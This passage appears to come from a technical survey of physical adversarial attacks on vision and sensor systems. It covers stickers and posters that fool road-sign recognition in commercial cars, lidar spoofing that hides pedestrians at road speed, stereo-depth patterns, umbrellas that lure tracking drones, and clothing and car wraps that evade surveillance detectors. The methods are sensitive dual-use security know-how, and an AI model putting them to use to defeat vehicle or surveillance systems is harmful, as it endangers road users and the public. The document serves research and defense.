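where x is the original image, f is the model and y* is the label the attacker wants. L is the loss, a number that gets smaller as the model becomes more confident in y*. But a camera never delivers x + δ itself. It delivers t(x + δ), where t stands for one particular view, with its own distance, angle, brightness and camera noise. The attacker can't know which views will occur, but can describe a range of likely ones, T, and minimize the average loss over that range:

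minimize E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y*)], with t drawn at random from T

E stands for the average over all those views. The size of the perturbation is also averaged over them, so the limit applies to the difference a camera would see rather than the difference in the file.

Nobody can compute an average over infinitely many views, so the program draws a few at random, t₁ to tₙ, and uses the average of their gradients:

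(1/n) Σ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y*), summed over i = 1, …, n

It changes the pattern slightly in the direction that lowers this average, then samples new views and repeats. To find that direction, it has to calculate how each point on the printed object affects each pixel in the camera's image. This is simple for a fixed view, because each camera pixel is a weighted mix of points on the object plus a constant.

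Suppose an attacker may change only one of two spots on a stop sign. Changing the first lowers the "stop sign" score by 3 points from nearby but raises it by 5 from farther away. Changing the second lowers it by 2 from either distance. An attack that used only the nearby view would choose the first spot. Averaged over both views, the first spot raises the score by 1 and the second lowers it by 2, so the new method chooses the second.

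Athalye and colleagues used the method to color a 3D-printed turtle so that an ImageNet classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognized a turtle twice. It labeled a baseball colored to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The classifier recognized both objects every time without the perturbation.

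These were white-box attacks. A pattern that has to work across a wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation. A low average loss also doesn't guarantee success in every view, as the two correctly classified turtle photographs show. That hardly matters for a single photograph, but a car takes many photographs of the same sign.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) developed a similar method, RP2, at about the same time, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They also minimized an average loss, but took some of their views from real photographs of road signs, because they thought simulated views could miss physical effects. They added a penalty for colors that a printer can't reproduce, and confined the perturbation to a few patches on the sign, shaped so that passers-by would take them for graffiti.

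The attack placed black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. Against a second classifier, stickers worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and had full access to them. The classifiers also received images already cropped to the sign, while a car's software first has to find the sign in the street. That difference led to an exchange of papers. Using data that Eykholt's team had shared, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported in October that the stickers failed against detectors. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who had seen no need to worry in July, had fooled both YOLO and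 Faster R-CNN with printed objects in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, though they needed large perturbations. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts part of this exchange, proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, so that the attacker doesn't have to alter every sign.

The sticker method still works on ordinary research classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers put two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances, the farthest under 5 meters. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Versions that the researchers had hardened against attacks read it correctly in 12.

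### A production car on a test track

In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues at Harman reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. They could see only the system's final output, so they designed altered speed-limit signs to fool their own classifiers, which served as surrogate models, and relied on the attacks transferring to the car. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work, so printing them all at full size would have been expensive.

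They therefore screened about 1,500 candidates on a television. They photographed the screen from different angles and distances and ran the photographs through a second classifier, which had not been used to make the signs. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in over 90% of the views in which it recognized the unaltered sign. The researchers printed some of these and placed them around a test track in Israel's Negev desert. They drove several laps at 30 to 70 kilometers per hour, in changing light, and read the system's output from the car's internal network.

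Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these worked on almost every lap. This is strong evidence that black-box attacks on a production car were possible. The printed signs had survived two rounds of selection, and the researchers never tried the rest on the car, so the 40% rate does not measure how often a newly computed sign would work.

The rate also depends on what they counted as a success. An attack succeeded if the car read the sign as the attacker's chosen speed limit, or if the sign-recognition system froze for about a minute, which nobody had expected. If the car didn't react, they counted the attack as a failure because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a reasonable response. In the largest test since then, no reaction counted as a success for the attacker.

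### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025. (Ningfei Wang also led the 2023 simulator study described in the first section.) They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in the physical world:

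- RP2, in a later version that Eykholt's team had adapted to detectors
- SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing"), by Zhao and colleagues (2019)
- FTE ("Fooling the Eyes"), by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), who had also reported success on one unnamed commercial car

None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the surrogates from the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better. The researchers then used two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to compute new stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign.

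One of the cars recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits and one recognized both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs give 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
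| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes were stop-sign attacks on the car that recognized both stop signs and speed-limit signs. That car read the altered speed-limit signs correctly every time.

The transfer rates in the original papers did not predict which attack would work on a car. RP2 had the lowest rate but produced one of the two successes, while FTE had by far the highest and produced none. One mass-market car was more vulnerable to two old attacks than most research models had been, and the other three resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues couldn't determine why, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or may be using an older model design.

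The researchers ran each combination three times, which is more than earlier studies had but too few to establish much about any single combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about once in 20 tries, and one that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three just as often. More runs would have taken so long that the sunlight would have changed. The researchers ran every test on a parking-garage roof on sunny afternoons, driving at the roof's speed limit of 5 miles per hour. They did not test appearing attacks on the cars.

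The paper also hides which cars it tested, listing five models, one of them a decoy, without linking results to names. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers, and their agreement included anonymity. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the successful attacks on the same car or check whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because they added up the total sales of all five brands, including the decoy, and assumed that every model a brand sells behaves like the one they tested.

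### Signs that a car remembers

While investigating why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars' displays didn't follow the camera from moment to moment. When a car recognized a speed limit sign, it showed the new limit only as it passed the sign, which makes sense because the limit begins there. The car that recognized both stop and speed limit signs kept showing a stop sign until it had passed the sign.

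To see how long this memory lasts, they parked each car and held up an unaltered sign at the roadside for one or three seconds. They took the sign away, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. The researchers call this spatial memorization. The car stores the sign's type and location, and drops them only after passing that location.

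Tracking software typically drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it, but spatial memorization has no such time limit. Because one reading is enough for the car to store a sign, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

This can make a success rate averaged over video frames very misleading. Suppose an attack always works during one half of the approach and never during the other, so its average is 50%. If it is a hiding attack, it always fails, because the car detects the real sign during the half when the attack doesn't work and remembers it. If it is an appearing attack, it always succeeds, because the car detects the false sign during the half when the attack works and remembers that.

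Spatial memorization can't fully explain the 28 failures, though. The fourth car showed no evidence of it, forgetting the stop sign every time, yet all six attacks on that car failed too. The car that two of the attacks fooled did have this memory, so those stickers must have kept the stop sign undetected for the whole approach.

### Twenty chances to see a sign

If a car has m separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and the moments are independent, the chances for the two kinds of attack are

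P(real sign stays hidden) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

where hⱼ is the chance that the hiding attack works at moment j and aⱼ is the chance that the appearing attack does.

Over an approach with 20 moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment works at all 20 in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of approaches. A false sign that fools the car only 10% of the time at each moment fools it at least once in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of approaches. To succeed in half of all approaches, the hiding attack would have to work 96.6% of the time at each moment, and the false sign only 3.4%.

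In practice, the moments aren't independent, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same pattern from nearly the same place in the same light. A model that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 20 moments have the same outcome, the hiding attack succeeds in 90% of approaches and the false sign appears in 10%. Real cars presumably fall between this case and full independence, but nobody outside the manufacturers knows where.

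The number of moments is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate it by dividing the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign by the distance the car travels while storing it. Their experiment showed that one second is enough to store a sign, but not whether a shorter time would be. A car traveling at 30 miles per hour covers 30 meters in about 2.2 seconds. If it needs a full second to store a sign, it gets about two chances, and the 90% hiding attack succeeds in 79% of approaches. If a single frame is enough, it gets about 45 chances at 20 frames per second, and the attack succeeds in 1% of approaches.

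Because of this uncertainty, Wang and colleagues averaged their estimates over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour. They applied the formula to white-box tests of the three attacks, using printed stop signs up to 30 meters away.

| Hiding attack (white-box) | Average success per frame | Success in its worst 5-meter stretch | Estimated success over a whole approach |
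|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

If these estimates are right, even an attacker with full access to the model would usually fail with RP2 or FTE. In tests on six other research detectors, the attacks' average success rate was 39.1% per frame and an estimated 12.6% per approach.

The formula can also reverse a comparison between attacks. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. With full access, the hiding version worked about three times as often per frame, but the appearing version had the higher estimated success over a whole approach, at 87.6% against 45.1%. In black-box tests, the estimates were 64.2% for the appearing version and 12.4% for the hiding version. Some refinements may also matter less than their per-frame results suggest. A design meant to make false signs work across more distances raised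 the success rate per frame by 22 percentage points, but raised the estimate per approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

The formula also depends on speed. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes over 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. That gives it six times as many chances to detect the sign, so the slow speed in the four-car test probably made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road. But the car barely moves between frames at that speed, which makes them even more alike than usual, so the real effect is likely smaller than the formula implies.

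Attacks that turn one sign into another, as Harman's did, don't fit either formula. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, where the system can first read the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work up close. Wang and colleagues leave this for future work.

### False signs, edge patches and infrared light

If the reasoning about memory is right, appearing attacks should do much better on real cars than hiding attacks. A 2025 study gives some evidence that they do. Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the four-car test, tested cars from two leading brands with posters made using a method called DiffSign.

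DiffSign starts with an image generator and a description of a sign from which the attacker has removed whatever people rely on most, such as the word "STOP". The program repeatedly adjusts the generator's inputs until a surrogate detector identifies the sign in the resulting picture, while a second loss term, based on CLIP, keeps the picture close to the altered description. The output might look like street art with a ghost or a panda on it. Unlike the readable signs that give orders to a vision-language model, it doesn't depend on the system reading any words. The method exploits the fact that people and detectors rely on different features. Removing the text from a stop sign cut the share of people who recognized it to 19%, while the detector still identified a stop sign in 82% of images.

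Outdoors, the posters fooled the surrogate in an average of 83.3% of frames across different distances, angles and lighting. The false stop sign did worst at night, at 47.8%. Transfer to six other detectors was also high, from 64% on YOLOv4 to 100% on Faster R-CNN.

In the commercial test, the researchers drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario, with the poster either in front of the car or off to one side. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. An observer in the back seat watched the dashboard and central display. A false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning, appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

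The gap between 97% and 6.67% fits the prediction but is a weak test of it, because the two studies used different attacks, signs and methods of making the patterns, and may have used different cars. A proper test would run hiding and appearing versions of one attack on the same car. Ma and colleagues also tested only two commercial systems, each with one type of sign, on a sunny afternoon.

Their posters were also imperfect disguises. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the images contained a real sign, and only 41% thought they were likely to see such an image in daily life.

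A false speed limit on a dashboard may only confuse the driver, but the consequences could be worse if the car acts on what it reads. Ma and colleagues therefore also ran a driving simulation in which the car reacted by itself. The car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for signs made with SIB or an earlier image-generator method. The detector noticed SIB's sign only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for testing on physical driving hardware, where the car's reactions change what its camera sees next.

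In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put an edge patch, a thin ring of perturbation, along the border of a sign. They left the number or symbol uncovered because drivers look at the middle. They trained a network to generate rings that match the sign's colors and texture, again averaging the loss over random views. The work did not involve a car. In image files, and with full access to each of four sign classifiers, the method's highest success rates ranged from 80% to 92%.

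For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 meters, at angles of up to 15 degrees. Lu and colleagues used much the same setup in 2017. The researchers cropped each photograph to the sign before running a classifier on it. The prints fooled the classifier they were made for 78.3% of the time and three others 43.3% to 51.7% of the time, and on the first classifier the rate fell with distance. The researchers used automated similarity scores, not human viewers, to judge how noticeable the rings were. The study shows that altering the border of a sign is enough to mislead a classifier at close range. Whether this would mislead a car's detector from 20 or 30 meters away is untested.

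Newer attacks replace the sticker with light. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) display patterns in near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras can detect. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it on remotely as a car approaches, so it doesn't have to stay on the sign for days, where someone might notice it. They report high success rates with two real signs at distances of up to 20 meters. They tested 12 sign-classification models, not the systems in cars on sale.

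## False distances in stereo cameras, lidar and drones that follow people

A car that recognizes the vehicle ahead must also judge how far away it is before deciding when to brake. Machines usually measure distance by comparing the views from two cameras, timing a pulse of laser light, or measuring how large a familiar object looks. Researchers have made all three methods give false distances, in some cases without fooling a neural network.

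The altered road signs in the last section are model-level attacks. The camera records the sign accurately, but the model misinterprets the picture. A sensor-level attack makes the sensor deliver false data, so even a perfect model would start from a wrong measurement. Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI similarly lists spoofing and jamming of sensors separately from adversarial attacks on models.

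### Two cameras and a repeating pattern

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Each records an object in a slightly different place, and the shift between the two pictures, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects. The distance is

depth = focal length × baseline ÷ disparity

where the baseline is the distance between the lenses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 meters, a disparity of 12 pixels means a depth of 1,000 × 0.12 ÷ 12 = 10 meters.

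Finding the disparity is the hard part. The software takes a small area of one picture and looks along the same row of the other for the best match. Unlike a license plate, a picket fence has many good matches. If its pickets repeat every 6 pixels, the correct match at 12 pixels looks the same as the wrong ones at 6, 18 and 24 pixels, which would put the fence at 20, 6.7 and 5 meters.

Driving closer doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. At 5 meters, the true disparity is 24 pixels and the pickets repeat every 12, so a match that is off by one picket still doubles the measured distance, to 10 meters.

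*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September announcement from the University of Florida, describes tests of this weakness. Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities found the same flaw across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern can exploit it. In one trial, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of that surface closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

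The announcement doesn't include the product names or the size of the errors, so it is hard to tell how dangerous the errors would be in traffic. It also leaves out how much the researchers knew about each system when they designed the patterns. But if conventional algorithms and AI models share the flaw, an attacker probably doesn't need a model's parameters. Rampazzi points out that the problem "can also happen naturally", since fences and other regularly spaced objects are common.

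*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) optimized the structure of a repeating patch to mislead stereo systems. Xing and colleagues report that the patch also worked on a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense, in real-world conditions. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) looked for general features that make a pattern effective, including repeated blocks, instead of computing every pixel. In its physical test, a ground vehicle drove to within 2 meters of the patches. The vehicle had no lidar to measure distances directly, so the researchers compared the models' distances with another estimate.

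Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, optimized a texture for an object's whole surface against neural networks that estimate stereo depth. This approach is closer to the model-level attacks on road signs. The texture exploits what a network has learned, whereas plain stripes exploit an ambiguity in the two pictures.

Attackers can also use light to create false depths in stereo cameras, which many drones rely on to avoid obstacles. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) did this without access to the software, and the attack worked on both conventional and AI-based stereo matching. A drone with other kinds of sensors may be able to resist it.

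*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that needs no light source of its own. The researchers scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera, which caused a streak in that side's picture and left the other clean. Where the streak appeared, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 meters away, when the real surface was 21 meters away. For the example camera above, that error would mean a disparity of 60 pixels instead of about 6. The clean picture didn't correct the error, because stereo depth depends on both pictures being right.

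### False echoes

Lidar measures distance more directly. It sends out laser pulses in many directions and times each echo:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

Lidar halves the time because the light travels out and back. An echo from 10 meters away takes about 67 billionths of a second, and one from 20 meters takes about 133. Each echo gives one point in a known direction, and together the points form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud.

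A basic lidar accepts any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting for an echo. An attacker can therefore create a false point by sending a pulse during that time, and the later the pulse arrives, the farther away the point appears. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), the goal was to make a false vehicle appear 5 to 8 meters ahead of the victim's car, close enough to cause hard braking.

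An attacker who waits for a lidar pulse and sends it back can't create a point closer than the attacking device, because the pulse has already traveled that far. To create a closer point, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire next and in which direction.

Even then, the detector may not recognize the false points as an object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) fed recorded false points into Baidu Apollo, a driving system whose detector is a neural network. None of them made it report an obstacle, because a real vehicle covered a much wider angle and produced many more points. The attack had fooled the sensor but not the detector, and an attacker who wants an object to appear has to fool both.

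To make an object disappear, the attacker only has to corrupt its lidar points. One method moves the points far away, or so close that they fall below the lidar's minimum range. The University of Florida (2022) announced that researchers there and at two other universities had used precisely timed lasers to create a blind spot large enough to hide moving pedestrians. A second method, high-frequency removal, needs no precise timing. The attacker fires pulses so rapidly that they drown out the real echoes and scatter the points at random distances.

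Attackers can also corrupt a sensor's data without lasers. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference to manipulate a lidar's output. heise online's *Study* describes University of Florida research in which thermal cameras showed phantom obstacles without the attacker having to touch the cameras.

### Lidar attacks at road speed

Earlier lidar attacks had worked only from within 15 meters, on targets moving at 5 kilometers per hour or less. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested whether an attack could work at ordinary driving speeds. Their roadside device finds a lidar by the infrared light it emits and keeps its own lasers pointed at it. They used it on a car approaching at up to 60 kilometers per hour, from as far as 110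 meters away.

They also tested two features of newer lidars:

- Timing randomization varies when the lidar fires, so an attacker can't predict the next pulse.
- Pulse fingerprinting appears to send pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and accepts an echo only if the gap matches.

Manufacturers added timing randomization and fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but both also hinder attackers. Timing randomization defeats attacks that create objects at chosen places. Fingerprinting blocks most high-frequency removal. In a laboratory test on two lidars with fingerprinting, the older removal attack erased at most about 20% of the points in the target area.

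Sato and colleagues got around fingerprinting by firing rapidly only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. The attacking laser could cool down the rest of the time, so it could fire much faster. With enough pulses, some pairs have the right gap by chance. This attack erased 96% of the points on one lidar and all of them on the other. Outdoors, it made a detector miss a parked car 12 meters away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

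In the road tests, a car with a lidar on its roof drove past a pedestrian standing beside a private road, four times at each of six speeds. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 kilometers per hour, and how often it did so without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, older removal attack | Same lidar, no attack | Hesai AT128 with fingerprinting, adaptive attack | Same lidar, no attack |
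|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

At this speed, a car needs about 20 meters to brake, not counting reaction time. The Livox results are alarming because the pedestrian stayed almost entirely hidden until it was too late to stop. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less effective.

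The result for the lidar with fingerprinting is weaker than its success rates suggest. The attack had a 50% success rate between 20 and 30 meters, but the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the falling success rate to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light and so didn't fire. At 40 meters, where the attack began to falter, a car at 60 kilometers per hour still has about 1.2 seconds before it must start braking, and a few detections in that time might be enough for it to stop.

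They also made a false wall appear in front of the moving car, in tests on an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern. At 60 kilometers per hour, the attack added an average of about 1,000 points when the wall was 20 to 30 meters ahead. As with false road signs, a few frames may be enough, in this case to make the car brake hard.

No driving software controlled the car in these high-speed tests. To test driving software, Sato and colleagues ran the open-source system Autoware.ai on a separate vehicle with an older lidar, at much lower speeds. At up to 5 kilometers per hour, the vehicle normally stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. At 15 kilometers per hour, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there and didn't move until the attack ended. The study shows that the attack can hide a pedestrian at road speed and cause a crash at walking speed.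 It is reasonable to expect a crash at road speed too, but the researchers didn't test for one.

The vehicle that crashed detected objects by grouping neighboring points in the point cloud into clusters, not by using a neural network. The attack had removed most of the points that would have formed the inflatable car's cluster.

The tests also assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. Commercial robotaxis may have defenses, including cross-checks with other sensors. Sato and colleagues informed several companies before publishing.

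### Umbrellas that draw a drone closer

Some drones can follow a person automatically. The user selects the person in one frame, and a neural network called a tracker draws a box around them in every later frame. Many of these drones infer distance from the size of that box:

box height = focal length × person's height ÷ distance

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 meters tall appears 150 pixels tall at a distance of 12 meters. If the box around the person shrinks to 75 pixels, the drone responds as if the person were 24 meters away. It flies forward until the box is back to 150 pixels.

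*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to pull drones toward the person they were following. The person opens a patterned umbrella and points it at the drone, and the pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone then approaches until that part looks as large as the person did at the start. If the part is 0.45 meters tall, a quarter of the person's height, the drone moves from 12 meters away to 3 meters away.

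The drone stops there because the box is the right size again. To bring it closer, the pattern has to guide the tracker to smaller and smaller regions as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated a series of shrinking distances while computing the pattern, and used Expectation over Transformation to allow for changes in angle and color.

They first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, with full access to its tracker. For safety, someone carried the drone by hand and moved it forward until the box returned to its original size. The patterns designed for shrinking distances brought it within half a meter in every trial with the two trackers tested, while patterns without that feature never did. The paper also reports 100% success at bringing the drone within 9 meters, but this is weaker evidence because the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 meters, so some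 trials began inside the limit.

The researchers then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to their software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m, counted as a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

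A net gun can reach a drone nine meters away, and the researchers used one to capture the DJI Mini 4 Pro in a demonstration. They give six meters as the range of a light-projection attack like DoubleStar. Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For six successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%.

During one attack on the Mini 4 Pro, the drone's screen showed the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella while the drone descended and flew forward at 5 meters per second, which supports the explanation. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones crashed because, unlike the Mini 4 Pro, they don't check the tracker's state.

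Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looks roughly like a standing person and wasn't designed to shrink distances. In tests between research trackers, patterns of this simpler type averaged a transfer score of 13.1%, compared with 4.0% for those designed to shrink distances. The feature that made the attack so effective with full access to a tracker also made it less effective on other trackers.

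Hiding behind an umbrella can't explain the result, since the other umbrellas failed. But the drones may have been following what looked like a smaller person. Xie and colleagues compared their patterns with printed photographs of the target on research trackers. The photographs scored 36.0% on average, against 53.6% for the patterns designed to shrink distances, and did much worse when the person or place changed. The tests on commercial drones included no such comparison, so a plain printed figure might have worked on those drones too.

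In a survey of 200 people, 78.6% saw nothing abnormal about using an umbrella on a dry day, and only 5.9% found the pattern on this one suspicious. People could use the umbrella to protect themselves from a stalker's drone, or to capture a police drone that is following them. Xie and colleagues reported the weakness to both manufacturers before publishing.

### Equipment, persistence and the source of the error

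| Attack | What the attacker needs | How long it can last | Where the error arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating stripes | A printed or projected pattern | While the pattern is in view | Matching the two pictures, with or without a neural network |
| Scratched lens | Access to the camera | Until someone repairs or replaces the lens | The optics |
| Lidar removal | A powerful laser that follows the target | While the laser stays on the lidar | The distance measurement |
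| FlyTrap | A printed umbrella and someone to hold it | While the umbrella faces the drone | The tracker, and the rule that turns box size into distance |

The lidar attack needs by far the most equipment. Sato and colleagues spent about $2,300 on parts, plus $11,400 on a laptop and laboratory instruments, though they say the most expensive instrument has cheaper substitutes. The attacker also has to stay nearby and keep the device running. Printed stripes need no power or aiming and can mislead every susceptible stereo camera that passes. They may also be hard to recognize as an attack, because an ordinary fence can cause the same error.

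The source of the error affects which repairs can work. Better training might stop a tracker from mistaking part of an umbrella for a person. Training can't bring back lidar points that never reached the model, although software could learn to recognize the random scatter that a removal attack leaves. Rampazzi makes a similar argument about stereo cameras. Her team looked for the cause of the false matches instead of training AI models on more examples of troublesome patterns.

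FlyTrap needs both an error by the tracking model, which puts the box in the wrong place, and a simple geometric rule that makes the drone fly forward when the box shrinks. A drone that measured its distance from the person directly might still follow the wrong part of the umbrella, but the shrinking box would no longer make it fly closer.

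## Patterned clothing and car wraps against surveillance cameras

The umbrella in the last section caused drones to miscalculate a person's position. Other patterns are meant to stop a camera's software from detecting a person or car. These hiding attacks leave the video untouched, but many surveillance systems use the detector's output to trigger alerts, save pictures or make footage searchable, so a person the detector misses may avoid all of that while in plain view.

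### Lowering the confidence

A pattern can hide a person or car without resembling anything, as long as it lowers the detector's confidence below the threshold for reporting one. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes hiding easier. A confidence of 90% that a car is present corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the threshold is 75%, or 3 to 1, the pattern has to divide those odds by more than 3. If the threshold is 25%, or 1 to 3, it has to divide them by more than 27.

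The first well-known patch for hiding people, a white-box attack, came from Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé at KU Leuven in Belgium in 2019. *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (Tangermann, 2019) described it as a colorful square that people could print and hang around their necks. The patch measured 40 by 40 centimeters and had to sit on the torso, according to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026). It cut the average precision of YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector, from 100% to 25.5% for people. Average precision combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

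### A shirt held up to the artist's own camera

In 2026, the artist Simon Weckert showed a reporter a newer pattern called Digital Camouflage. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera while a large screen showed a green box around him, labeled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held up Weckert's shirt, which has blurry green and pink shapes, came back when he moved the shirt away, and disappeared again when he put it back.

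It is fairly clear from this that the shirt caused the failure, but less clear that its pattern did, because a shirt held out in front of someone also covers much of the body. Koebler doesn't mention a comparison with a plain shirt or give a success rate.

The camera was Weckert's own and ran a version of YOLO. He started with a random pattern, checked YOLO's confidence score for a person, and kept changing the colors and shapes to lower it. His real target is the cameras outside Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin subway station. They are the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition, and the police won't say which algorithm the cameras use. Many such cameras run some form of YOLO, so it is a sensible surrogate model, but Weckert says he can't claim that the shirt works at the station. He plans to release a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

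In an earlier project, Weckert pulled a red wagon full of phones through Berlin and created a false traffic jam on Google Maps. Anyone could check the map to see whether it had worked. But the output of the Kottbusser Tor cameras goes to the police, so he can't use it to improve the shirt.

### A wrapped Toyota and a real license-plate camera

The second case involved a product in use, Flock Safety's roadside cameras, which photograph passing cars and record their license plates and other features. Volunteers have mapped more than 135,000 plate-reading cameras in the United States, about four-fifths of them Flock's, according to Good Morning America (2026).

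Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, runs a project called noRecognition that generates patterns to confuse surveillance systems. In August 2026, he and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying afterward, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reported that the camera saw the car but didn't classify it as a car, and cautioned that this was a single test and that the video wasn't out yet.

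The fuller account in September was less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages:

- Without a wrap, the camera was over 90% confident that it saw a vehicle.
- With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect.
- With the windows wrapped as well, the camera didn't trigger.

Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. If he is right, the full wrap had to cut the odds by more than two-thirds.

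The result is evidence that a Flock camera can miss a car in plain view, but the reports don't give the number of times the car passed in each condition. They also don't mention a test with plain vinyl over the same windows, so the pattern's own effect is unknown. Windows help make a car recognizable, and covering them with anything might have lowered the camera's confidence.

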